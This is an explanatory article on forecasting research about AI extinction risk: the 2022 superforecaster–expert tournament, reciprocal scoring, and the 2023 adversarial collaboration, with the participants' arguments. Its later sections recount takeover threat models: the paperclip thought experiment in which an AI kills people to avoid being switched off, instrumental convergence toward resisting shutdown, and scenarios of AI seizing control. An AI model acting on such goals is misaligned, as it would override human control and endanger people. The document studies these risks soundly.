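# Superforecasters' and AI experts' estimates of AI extinction risk, from the 2022 persuasion tournament to the follow-up studies

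## Who were the two groups, and how far apart were they in 2022?

In a large forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert estimated a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, a generalist with a proven record of accurate predictions, estimated 0.38%. After four months of discussion, with cash prizes for useful arguments, the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters'.

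The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which works on forecasting methods, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. An existential risk is a danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and participants forecast such dangers from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural causes such as asteroids. Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, runs FRI with Josh Rosenberg and the psychologist Philip Tetlock.

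Karger described the project's origins in *#200*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He and Tetlock applied for a grant in the summer of 2021. COVID-19 had made people more worried about pandemics, and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, which included a table of his own probabilities for each existential risk. Many people cited the table, though it held one man's judgments on several fields. Other figures came from op-eds, think-tank reports and a quick survey at a conference, and their definitions ranged from AI having some bad effect to AI killing everyone. FRI spent about six months on definitions so that people who gave different numbers would be disagreeing about the same event.

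### The participants

Superforecasters are people whose forecasts have proved unusually accurate, mostly on geopolitical and economic questions that resolve within about two years, such as who will win a foreign election, what the price of gold will be, or whether protests will break out in some country. Tetlock and his colleagues identified them in earlier government-funded tournaments, as the Good Judgment Project. Their record is evidence of skill, but on a different kind of problem from those in the XPT. Karger noted that most forecasting research concerns events with a true probability between 20% and 80%, whereas the XPT asked about events decades away to which many participants gave less than 1%. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, sees only limited evidence that superforecasters' accuracy carries over to technical subjects, long horizons or unprecedented events.

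The experts typically worked in academic departments, research labs or think tanks, as Matt Clancy notes in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which draws on the tournament's forecasts. According to the tournament's report, as quoted in a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), two analysts sorted applicants by publication record and work history, and a third rater settled their disagreements. The experts therefore qualified through their knowledge of a field rather than any forecasting record.

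*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023), the tournament's full report, counts 169 forecasters, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Some of FRI's posts reverse the two numbers, which cannot be right because Hadshar's table of AI forecasts includes 88 superforecasters.

Only about 30 of the 80 experts specialized in AI. About ten specialized in nuclear weapons, and others in biological threats or existential risk in general. Everyone answered the main questions on every danger in the tournament, including AI, but FRI's "domain expert" medians for AI use only the AI experts' forecasts. The gap in AI risk forecasts is therefore between 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

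Neither group was a random sample. Karger wrote to many superforecasters personally and posted on a forum where they organize their work. Three replied that they thought the risks were too small to justify taking part. If others stayed away for the same reason, the superforecasters who took part were somewhat more worried than superforecasters in general. Karger suspects that some of the most alarmed experts also stayed away, because they preferred to spend their time reducing the risk.

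### Four stages, and what FRI paid for

The XPT had 59 questions. All participants had to answer the questions on catastrophe and extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each also received a random subset of the 45 shorter-run questions, such as those on AI progress, and could answer more of them. A few people answered every question.

Participants worked on an online platform in four stages. First, each person submitted forecasts without seeing anyone else's. FRI then put superforecasters into teams, and experts from all the fields into separate teams, to discuss the questions and revise their forecasts. In the third stage, it merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the combined teams argued and revised again. Finally, each team read other teams' forecasts, and members could revise once more if they had learned something new. Participants had to explain their forecasts in writing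 throughout, producing more than five million words. According to Clancy, people typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

FRI paid participants for persuasion and for accuracy. For persuasion, teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and the winners received cash. For questions that would resolve soon, FRI could reward accuracy by waiting and comparing the forecasts with the outcomes. That would not work for questions about 2100, because most of the participants will be dead by then, and no one would be alive to receive payment if humanity had gone extinct. Waiting might not settle who had been right, either. If one forecaster said 1%, another said one in a million, and extinction did not occur, neither forecast would look clearly wrong.

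Some months before the XPT, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock, 2022) argued that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly for these reasons, and that organizers should add "intersubjective" measures, which test how well a person predicts other people's judgments. FRI used one such measure, reciprocal scoring, for every date after 2030. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, earning a higher score for a closer prediction.

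For example, two invented participants, Ann and Ben, guess each group's median forecast of AI extinction by 2100. Ann guesses 0.5% for the superforecasters and 4% for the experts, while Ben guesses 2% and 10%. The medians turn out to be 0.38% and 3%, so Ann misses by 0.12 and 1 percentage points, and Ben by 1.62 and 7. (This example uses plain distance instead of the actual scoring formula.) Ann gets the better score, and FRI can pay her in 2022, 78 years before the question resolves.

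That payment doesn't depend on whether Ann is right about AI. The argument for it is that careful forecasters base their views on the evidence, so anyone trying to predict those views has a reason to study the evidence too. But Ann can also do well just by knowing the group she is predicting, and the XPT results give some reason to worry about this. Superforecasters beat experts at reciprocal scoring, though only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Hadshar acknowledges that superforecasters may have won because they are a small social circle who have discussed forecasts with one another for years.

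The participants with the best reciprocal scores were also the least worried about AI extinction. Among superforecasters, the top fifth by reciprocal score (16 people) had a median estimate of 0.088% for AI extinction by 2100. Among AI experts, the top fifth (five people) had a median of 0.24%, less than a tenth of the figure for AI experts as a whole. If people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also good at predicting events, that is a reason to lean toward the lower estimates. However, the evidence for such a link comes only from short-range questions, and five experts is a very small sample.

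The incentives might have pushed the estimates down, since nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. The blogger Scott Alexander considers this possibility in *The Extinction Tournament* and points out that most of the money rewarded good arguments, correct forecasts of intermediate events such as a small pandemic, and correct guesses at what others would say. That removes the simplest version of the problem, but it does not give anyone an incentive to estimate extinction risk accurately, and no known scheme does so.

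### The estimates for AI

FRI asked about two outcomes. An AI catastrophe means that AI causes the deaths of over a tenth of humanity (more than 800 million people in a world of eight billion) within five years. AI extinction, in the XPT, means that AI reduces the human population below 5,000. Both definitions depend on how many people remain alive, so a world in which machines hold power permanently but nearly everyone survives would meet neither. Ord, who defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, would presumably count it as one.

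FRI reports medians (the middle answer when all the answers are put in order), which makes sense given how widely the answers varied. At the first stage, one superforecaster put AI extinction by 2030 at 21.9%. In a group of 88, that answer would raise the average by about 0.25 percentage points, roughly 2,500 times the group's final median of 0.0001%. The median doesn't depend on how extreme such an answer is, but for the same reason it hides a worried minority.

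These are the final medians that Hadshar gives, with the ratio between them added:

| Outcome | Group | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI catastrophe | Experts ÷ superforecasters | | 35 | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
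| AI extinction | AI experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI extinction | Experts ÷ superforecasters | | 200 | 37 | 7.9 |

The groups' estimates for the near future differ most in proportion. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2030 is one in a million, and the experts' is one in 5,000, or 200 times higher. For extinction by 2100, the experts' median is about eight times higher, but the gap between the groups grows from almost nothing in the 2030 forecasts to 2.6 percentage points for extinction and nearly 10 for catastrophe.

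As Karger told Rodriguez and Harris, the choice between comparing the estimates by ratio or by percentage points depends on the use. A cost-benefit calculation multiplies the probability by the damage, so an eightfold difference in probability becomes an eightfold difference in expected loss. But someone who wants to keep the risk of catastrophe under 5%, for example, cares about the percentages themselves. The superforecasters' 2% is already below that limit, while the experts' 12% would have to fall by more than half.

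The two groups disagreed mostly about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, meaning deaths on a vast scale. Their forecasts imply similar chances that such a catastrophe would end in extinction, about 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts. These percentages are only a rough guide, because they come from dividing each group's median extinction forecast by its median catastrophe forecast.

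The experts' estimates were in line with earlier published figures, while the superforecasters' were low. Ord had estimated a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2120, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had estimated 5% by 2070. A survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom had produced an estimate of 5% for extinction by 2100, and the estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was 1.9%. The definitions and dates vary too much for a close comparison, and nobody had asked superforecasters such questions before. More fundamentally, all numbers this small are open to doubt, because people's answers can shift by orders of magnitude with the format of the question.

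### AI beside nuclear war and pandemics

Superforecasters and experts both put the chance of extinction from non-human causes, such as asteroid impacts, at about 0.004% by 2100. Karger counts this among his favorite findings because the historical record gives forecasters a base rate for these risks. Where they had no such record, the experts gave higher estimates than the superforecasters.

FRI found that the gap between experts and superforecasters, in percentage points, was widest on AI and much narrower on nuclear war. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20%, and the median superforecaster put it at 9%. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 6% and 1%. On AI catastrophe, the AI experts' median was ten points higher than the superforecasters'. That gap is nearly as large as the eleven-point gap on catastrophe from any cause, though the expert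 figure for any cause comes from experts in every field.

However, the ratio between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates was almost as large for nuclear war as for AI. Nuclear experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. For AI, the experts' estimate was about eight times the superforecasters'. Something peculiar to AI experts, such as a professional culture of alarm, would not explain why nuclear experts differ from superforecasters by almost the same factor.

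The superforecasters' own ranking of the dangers, by 2100, was this:

| Danger | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Non-human causes, such as asteroids | 0.05% | 0.0043% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear war to kill nearly everyone. They rated pandemics below both on each measure. The pathogen estimates come from a less thorough process than the others. FRI's funders worried that open discussion could spread dangerous information, so FRI left those questions out of the main tournament and asked them in a single survey afterward, without team debate or revision.

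People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates of the risk from nuclear weapons and biological threats. This suggests that people disagreed partly about how fragile the world is in general, and that arguments about AI alone could not have resolved that part of the disagreement.

In the survey after the tournament, FRI also asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070, where AGI means cheap AI that can fully replace human labor, or an equally deep economic transformation. This assumption raised the median estimate of AI extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% among the 78 superforecasters who replied, and from 2% to 6% among the 21 to 23 AI experts who replied. For extinction by 2200, under the same assumption, the medians were 3% and 7%. The experts' median was thus about nine times the superforecasters' without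 the assumption, six times with it, and little more than twice with the longer horizon. A good part of the reason for the superforecasters' low estimates for 2100 was therefore their view of timing.

The groups were closer on the pace of AI itself. The superforecasters' median year for the arrival of an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of capabilities, was 2060, and the experts' was 2046. The superforecasters expected AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2050, and the experts by 2038. They disagreed more about AI's consequences. The experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave a 2% to 3% chance.

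The two groups were also closer on what to do. FRI asked how participants would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the dangers, and both groups gave AI the largest share. Both also gave AI the most when dividing $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on prevention, though after the tournament the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first on that question. The superforecasters evidently considered a 0.38% risk high enough to justify more work on AI.

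### What four months of argument changed

The superforecasters' median estimate for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.5% in the private opening stage and 0.38% at the end. The AI experts' median fell from 6% to 3%. The gap shrank from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, and the experts' median went from 12 times the superforecasters' to about 8 times. All of the narrowing came from the experts, since the superforecasters also lowered their estimate, which moved them further from the experts.

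When Karger gave these figures to Rodriguez and Harris, he warned that the change in the gap is statistically significant by the usual test only if one treats the forecasts as independent. News about AI safety during those months may also have reassured the experts without any help from the superforecasters. Dropout could also explain the change. About 51% of experts left the tournament early, against 19% of superforecasters, according to figures that another reader cites under FRI's announcement. If the more worried experts left first, the experts' median could have fallen without anyone changing their mind. Karger also saw some convergence on AI extinction by 2050 and on total extinction risk, but overall he judged persuasion "largely a wash". FRI reports that few minds changed even among the most active participants. It had too few early forecasts on the shorter-run questions to measure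 any movement.

The quality of the debate varied. Karger, who followed it as it happened, recalls an expert who based a forecast on Ord's book and a superforecaster who replied that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence. The two made no progress after that. In other exchanges, someone pointed out a fact that another person had missed, and that person revised their forecast. Several participants who commented on FRI's announcement blamed the format. They had argued in written threads with about a dozen mostly anonymous teammates, and one remembered waiting more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. The forecasts closed on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

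Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, a paper in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, ask what sort of reasoner would behave like this. They find the lack of movement puzzling if participants were Bayesians. A Bayesian starts from a prior probability and revises it as evidence comes in, according to a fixed rule:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

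The likelihood ratio is the number of times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

If the two groups had disagreed only because they knew different things, sharing what they knew should have brought their estimates together. Suppose two forecasters both start at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. One knows something that multiplies the odds by six, which gives 5.7%, and the other knows something that halves them, which gives 0.5%. These figures are close to the opening medians of the XPT. If the two then share what they know and each applies both factors, they both reach odds of 3 to 99, or 2.9%. In the XPT, the AI experts did end at 3%, but the superforecasters ended at 0.38%.

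The example assumes that the two start with the same odds and agree on how strongly each piece of evidence counts. If only their starting odds differ, two perfect Bayesians who share all their evidence will multiply their odds by the same factor, so the ratio between their odds will not change. Failure to converge therefore does not show that anyone reasoned badly, though it counts against the hopeful view that the groups disagreed only because one had facts the other lacked.

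Karger and colleagues favor the explanation that people with limited time and attention look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when an embarrassing accuracy check is further away. Two of their findings fit this. The participants most convinced of AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, where any errors would soon have been obvious. They also overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk.

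The contrast between long-range and short-range forecasts could also have an innocent explanation. Someone who expects the danger to come from systems that nobody has built yet should expect the next couple of years to look fairly normal, and Karger has said that an exponential curve and a flat line are hard to tell apart near the beginning. The misjudgment of other people's views is harder to excuse, because reciprocal scoring paid participants to predict those views accurately. But both findings concern the people who worried most, so they don't explain why the superforecasters ended up slightly less concerned after months of hearing the case for concern.

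### Follow-up studies

- 2023: FRI held an adversarial collaboration, in which 11 people with low estimates of AI risk and 11 with high ones argued for eight weeks.
- 2025: The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the two groups on 38 XPT questions that had resolved by the middle of the year.
- 2025 onward: FRI has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public.
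- May to June 2026: FRI asked about AI catastrophe in the ninth wave of LEAP.

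## Did eight weeks of structured argument in 2023 bring the groups closer?

The groups moved only slightly closer, and much of the movement had little to do with the argument. In April and May 2023, FRI brought together 11 "skeptics", who had very low estimates of AI risk, and 11 "concerned" participants, who had high ones. The skeptics' median estimate of the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the study and lists every participant's estimate before and after it, with the reasons people gave for changing.

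### The complaint about the tournament

Some readers of the XPT results thought nobody had changed their mind in 2022 because the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the case for worrying about AI. Scott Alexander, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, suspected that many participants had barely come across arguments about AI extinction before. He thought this might even be true of some of the "AI experts", if their work was building robot arms. He doubted that a couple of months of discussion, with a dozen other questions to answer at the same time, was long enough for even a smart person to absorb the subject.

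Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters in the XPT, had a similar complaint. He noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise, though he met only a small fraction of the participants. The organizers asked him to concentrate on at least 15 of the 59 questions and encouraged him to cover more, but he would rather have argued about a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Many other superforecasters thought the recent progress in AI was hype, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who could not see how an AI could ever understand causality. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of cause and effect, and the man began to think the problem might be solvable. Another participant, Damien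 Laird, recalled that comments and chat messages dwindled as the tournament went on.

The 2023 study works as a reply to these complaints, but FRI cannot have designed it to answer all of them. Laird published his on March 1, a month before the study began, but Alexander and McCluskey wrote in July, after it had ended. Alexander mentions that FRI had called back a few XPT forecasters in May and that they mostly hadn't changed their minds, probably referring to this study.

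### Who took part

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work on a shared study. Each side has to describe the other's position fairly, and both agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Scientists normally go on to collect that evidence, but FRI's participants couldn't because their question was about 2100. They looked instead for events by 2030 that would change their estimates.

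FRI chose the skeptics from XPT participants who had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. It preferred people who had explained their forecasts well and were good to work with. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The label "skeptic" is relative, since several of them considered themselves worried about AI, and one said that for the skeptics "a 1% risk is a high risk".

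FRI sought people for the concerned group who it expected would put the chance of an AI existential catastrophe above 10%. It started with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that funded the study. It then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew AI well, including people from the research organizations Rethink Priorities and Epoch. Several members of this group had strong public track records on short-range forecasts.

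The 2023 study offered better conditions for persuasion than the XPT, but its two groups started much further apart. The median skeptic started at 0.10%, about a quarter of the XPT superforecasters' 0.38%, even though the outcome was somewhat broader. The median concerned participant started at 25%, about eight times the XPT experts' 3%. By the odds rule from the previous section, moving from 0.38% to 3% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 8, while moving from 0.10% to 25% requires a ratio of about 330.

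### Reading, calls and written debate

FRI asked the skeptics to prepare by reading Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century*, a series of essays arguing that advanced AI could make this century decisive for humanity, and other material that Open Philanthropy staff recommended. Most of the skeptics also attended three one-hour question sessions with specialists in AI risk from Google's AI lab DeepMind, the British government's research agency ARIA, and Open Philanthropy. The concerned group had no equivalent preparation on the skeptics' arguments.

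Most of the debate took place in writing, on an online forum where participants also entered their forecasts. Moderators opened threads on the main points of disagreement and stepped in a few times when an exchange turned combative. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with one member of the other group. The two had to summarize each other's views and then think of events that might change their minds. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these calls, each an hour long, and let a few pairs talk without a moderator.

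FRI asked for three to ten hours of work a week and paid by the hour. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, the most FRI would pay for over eight weeks, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics' extra reading and question sessions explain some of the difference, but the skeptics also chose to spend longer on their forecasts and explanations. These superforecasters therefore put in the time that may have been lacking in 2022.

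### What would count as an existential catastrophe

Human extinction would count, and so would an "unrecoverable collapse" that began before 2100. In such a collapse, for at least a million consecutive years, either world output would have to stay below $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars, roughly 1% of its present level, or the human population would have to stay below one million.

AI would count as the cause if more than 80% of a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers believed that the catastrophe wouldn't have happened without developments in AI after 2022. An AI catastrophe could therefore be caused by a terrorist who used AI to design a virus, or by an AI acting on its own. It would not count if all humans chose to become digital beings, or if AI took over permanently but more than a million people survived and the economy stayed above the threshold.

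### How far the estimates moved

| | Skeptics, start | Skeptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |

The concerned group's final mean should probably be 23.4%, which is the average of the individual estimates that FRI lists.

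The gap between the medians shrank from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, and nearly all of the change came from the more worried group, as in the XPT. The two groups' estimates still did not overlap at the end of the 2023 study. The highest estimate among the skeptics was 2%, and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4%.

The skeptics' median rose while their mean fell, but neither change matters much. The median rose because one person in the middle of the group raised their estimate from 0.1% to 0.12%. The mean fell because the two skeptics with the highest estimates lowered them, from 3% to 2% and from 1.5% to 1%, and these reductions were larger than all the increases combined.

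Part of the disagreement might have been about whether AI could kill the last survivors, since someone could think that AI may well kill billions of people but would fail to reach everyone in remote places. FRI therefore also asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median skeptic gave this 1%, and the median concerned participant gave it 32%. The skeptics thought this much more likely than existential catastrophe, and the ratio between the groups' estimates was 32 to 1, compared with 167 to 1 for existential catastrophe at the end of the study. In percentage points, however, the gap was wider than for existential catastrophe, at 31 points. Doubts about whether AI could kill everyone explain some of the skeptics' low estimates, but most of the disagreement is about whether AI will kill even 60% of humanity.

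### Why individuals changed their estimates

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, five kept them and none raised them:

| Participant | Start | End | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 55% | An AI takeover without extinction seemed more likely than before |
| 2 | 60% | 30% | Growing awareness of AI risk made a slowdown in research more likely |
| 6 | 25% | 20% | People had reacted more seriously in recent months than expected |
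| 7 | 22.9% | 17.5% | *Homo sapiens* had a less bleak record of wiping out related species than expected |
| 8 | 21% | 18% | The original estimate had left out regulation |
| 11 | 4% | 2.4% | None |

Participants 2, 6 and 8 pointed to society's response to AI. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, and over the next two months governments and newspapers took up the subject of AI risk. By the end of May, many of the field's leading figures had signed a public statement about it. These three participants account for 38 of the 55 percentage points by which the group's estimates fell in total, and Participant 2 alone accounts for 30.

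It's hard to know what would have happened without the study, because FRI had no comparison group of worried people who went through the same two months without the debate. Participants 2 and 6 would probably have changed their estimates anyway, but Participant 8's case is less clear. Participant 8 reported thinking "a bit more deeply" about regulation, and several skeptics had been arguing that forecasts of doom leave out how people will respond to danger. The debate may have prompted the thought, though Participant 8 did not credit it. A worried person could also lower their estimate by a similar amount without any debate. Alexander, who took no part in the study, lowered his estimate of AI extinction from 33% to between 20% and 25% after reading the XPT results.

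Participant 1 credited the project, naming both the forum discussions and the quick forecasts FRI had requested along the way, but had hardly adopted the skeptics' view. Participant 1 now gave a 10% chance that AI takes control and humans survive, perhaps because the AI needs time to use up the Earth's resources or finds some reason to keep people alive. The definition of existential catastrophe excludes this outcome, so Participant 1's estimate fell, but the lower number offers little reassurance to someone worried about humanity losing control.

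Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, one made no change and one corrected a typo. The largest increase was from 0.4% to 1.1%. The participant who made it had begun to worry about a period in which AIs exert more and more control over people but are not yet clearly superior, which might tempt either side into conflict. This participant also thought it more likely than before that an AI would have no connection with humans.

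The most worried skeptic raised their estimate after discussing instrumental convergence (the idea that agents with very different goals would all seek resources and resist being shut off) and after learning that another person was more worried than expected. After the project formally ended, the skeptic lowered the estimate to 2%, one percentage point below where it began, having noticed that regulation was becoming more likely and expecting it to hold back open-source AI and so slow the whole technology. The prospect of regulation lowered estimates in both groups.

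One skeptic changed position through reasoning that was not specific to AI. During a call, this person considered how likely it was that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, and guessed about 50%. Any change would almost certainly be upward. Someone who expects their forecast to rise, with no comparable chance of a fall, should raise it now, because today's forecast should equal the average of the forecasts they expect to hold later. The skeptic raised the forecast tenfold. A later revision, made "with frankly very little in the way of logic", took it to one in a million, a hundred times the original figure. These changes have no visible effect on the group's average.

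Several other changes were closer to technical corrections. When estimates are this low, a closer reading of the definition can matter as much as the other side's arguments. One skeptic matched the estimate to calculations made for a different question. Another stopped rounding up out of general caution. A third went from 0.1% to 0.3% after realizing that a collapse beginning before 2100 would count even if extinction came later, and after learning how worried some AI developers were. The same person then lowered the estimate to 0.2% after working out that an economy under $1 trillion would mean the deaths of at least 85% of humanity.

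### Did each side understand the other?

At the end of the project, FRI asked everyone to name each side's three best arguments. It then grouped the answers by theme to compare the skeptics' own arguments with the concerned group's version of them, and vice versa.

The lists match fairly well. FRI found six main themes in the skeptics' case, and the concerned group reproduced four of them, including the difficulty of killing everyone and the shortage of real-world evidence. The concerned group left out the skeptics' doubts that an AI would want to harm large numbers of people and their view that 2100 is too soon for AI that dangerous. The skeptics did slightly better, reproducing five of the concerned group's six themes and missing only the claim that survival requires many things to go right. They also attributed to the concerned group an argument for precaution that the group itself had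 emphasized much less.

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main source of the disagreement. The survey partly supports this conclusion, but FRI itself judged the match, and naming an argument is a fairly easy test of understanding. Most people can list the reasons for a religion or political party they reject. A harder test would be to have skeptics write out the case for concern, mix their answers with those of people who are concerned, and see whether outsiders could tell them apart.

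FRI also asked how satisfied participants were with the other group. Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied or very satisfied and one was dissatisfied. Six of the concerned participants were satisfied or very satisfied and three were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. FRI did not ask directly whether people felt understood, though some volunteered that the other side had misread their arguments or had its facts wrong.

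The report's summary calls all this "moderate" evidence against the idea that poor engagement, weak participants or misunderstanding kept the groups apart, while its conclusion calls it "strong". "Moderate" seems right. Alexander's explanation is now much less plausible for these 11 skeptics. They had read the case for concern, questioned specialists about it and spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and they could repeat the main arguments, but their median estimate was still 0.12%.

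But they had also already resisted persuasion once. FRI picked them because their XPT forecasts were below 1%, so a superforecaster whom the tournament had persuaded to go above 1% would not have been eligible. The study is good evidence that some well-informed people stay skeptical. It is much weaker evidence of how a typical superforecaster would respond to the same 80 hours, which was the more interesting part of Alexander's objection.

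The 2023 study also partly addresses McCluskey's complaint about expertise. Its concerned group knew the case for AI risk and could present it well, which may not have been true of the XPT's experts. But McCluskey had asked for substantial expertise in machine learning. FRI recruited AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists, and it is unclear how many of them build machine learning systems.

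Some readers of the XPT had suspected the reverse problem, that AI experts spend too much time with people who agree with them and have rarely faced a thoughtful skeptic. The study tested this less thoroughly, since the concerned participants had no reading list and their median hours were well under half the skeptics'. FRI wonders whether a longer project, with more background research and more time together in person, would have achieved more.

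### How often adversarial collaborations change minds

Few participants changed their minds over the eight weeks, which is about what one would expect from similar projects. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations, mostly in psychology and economics. About 34% said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% gave answers the researchers classed as complicated. One scholar said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". Often the two sides had found that each theory held under different conditions.

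These figures probably overstate how well the method works. Everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished a collaboration, and those who had given up in frustration did not respond. The scholars also reported their own changes of mind from memory, and they were not neutral judges. Five complained that their opponent had not changed their view enough given the results, while nobody said the results had favored the opponent. Tetlock, who co-wrote the survey and worked on FRI's study, has promoted adversarial collaboration for years, so he had no obvious reason to play down its successes.

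By a simple count, FRI's participants were more flexible than the scholars. Excluding the typing error, 15 of the 22 changed their estimates, and 11 of them moved toward the other group. But FRI recorded numbers, so the count treats a change from 0.05% to 0.07% the same as a change from 60% to 30%. A scholar looking back on a collaboration would probably not describe the smaller one as a change of belief. The count mainly shows that half the participants can move toward the other group and still leave a gap of 20 percentage points.

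FRI's researchers seem to have grown more cautious about the method. Their original report was subtitled "Exploring the Potential and Pitfalls of Adversarial Collaboration". Their follow-up paper, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), published in *Risk Analysis* that December, was subtitled "Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration".

The scholars had a large advantage over FRI's participants because they had designed experiments together and could look at the results. Even so, only about a third reported a clear change of belief. FRI's skeptical and concerned participants had each other's arguments and two months of news to go on. Most of the forecasting questions they devised to test those arguments will not resolve until 2030.

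## What reasons does each side give for its estimate?

The skeptics think AI could wipe out humanity by 2100 only if a long series of unlikely events all happened within a few decades. The concerned participants think people will survive AI much more capable than themselves only if many difficult things go right. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, most of the written debate in 2023 was about four questions: how soon AI could become dangerous, what goals it would have, whether it could kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The XPT teams had argued about much the same questions in 2022.

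FRI published the 2023 remarks under invented names. Skeptics have names beginning with A to K, and concerned participants have names beginning with P to Z.

### The skeptics' case

Many skeptics accept that AI may one day be dangerous but think 2100 is too soon. Gus thought it would take new conceptual breakthroughs to turn the pattern-matching systems of 2023 into agents with their own goals. Ash doubted that AI could threaten everyone without major advances in robotics, and knew how hard it is to keep machines running. Another reason is that companies and customers take years to adopt an invention even after it works. Some XPT teams added that enthusiasts had expected human-level AI too soon in the past.

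Skeptics also argued that a very capable AI might have no reason to kill people. Gus imagined an AI that was just as happy doing pure mathematics, and put the chance that a sentient AI would seek human extinction at 15%. Blake pointed out that people kill the cockroaches in their homes but don't try to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. Ash noted that violence is risky and uses up resources, which is why predators choose carefully when to attack. Another skeptic expected AIs to pick up human values from the human data they are trained on.

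Eve made a more technical version of this argument, borrowed from Andrei Plakhov of the Russian technology company Yandex. Plakhov objects to a well-known thought experiment in which a factory owner tells an AI to make as many paper clips as possible. The AI kills everyone, because people might switch it off and because it needs the Earth's resources for paper clips. Plakhov says engineers don't set goals like that. They use regularization, a training technique that makes a solution's simplicity and modest size part of the goal. A realistic goal would be to make a lot of paper clips in a short time on a fixed budget, with a reward that levels off. A quadrillion paper clips in a year could then score worse than a billion in six months, and the AI would gain nothing by seizing the planet, though it might still steal, evade taxes or injure workers.

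Wesley, from the concerned group, replied that mathematical results on power-seeking also cover agents whose rewards level off. These results weaken the claim that a limited reward makes an AI safe but, as Wesley conceded, are not a general proof that AI is dangerous. Wesley also thought Plakhov was addressing the wrong concern, since machine learning researchers who worry about AI mostly expect it to understand what people want, and fear that it won't care. Eve still did not see how ordinary misbehavior could lead to the end of the world.

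The skeptics think an AI trying to kill everyone would struggle to reach the last survivors. Claire gave the example of Iqaluit, a town of nearly 10,000 people in the Canadian Arctic with no road to the outside world. Ike estimated that more than seven million people in Papua New Guinea live by subsistence in rural areas. One XPT team put the population of uncontacted tribes at about 10,000, twice the tournament's threshold for extinction. Ike also thought that an all-out nuclear war was highly likely to kill 60% of humanity but unlikely to kill 99.99%.

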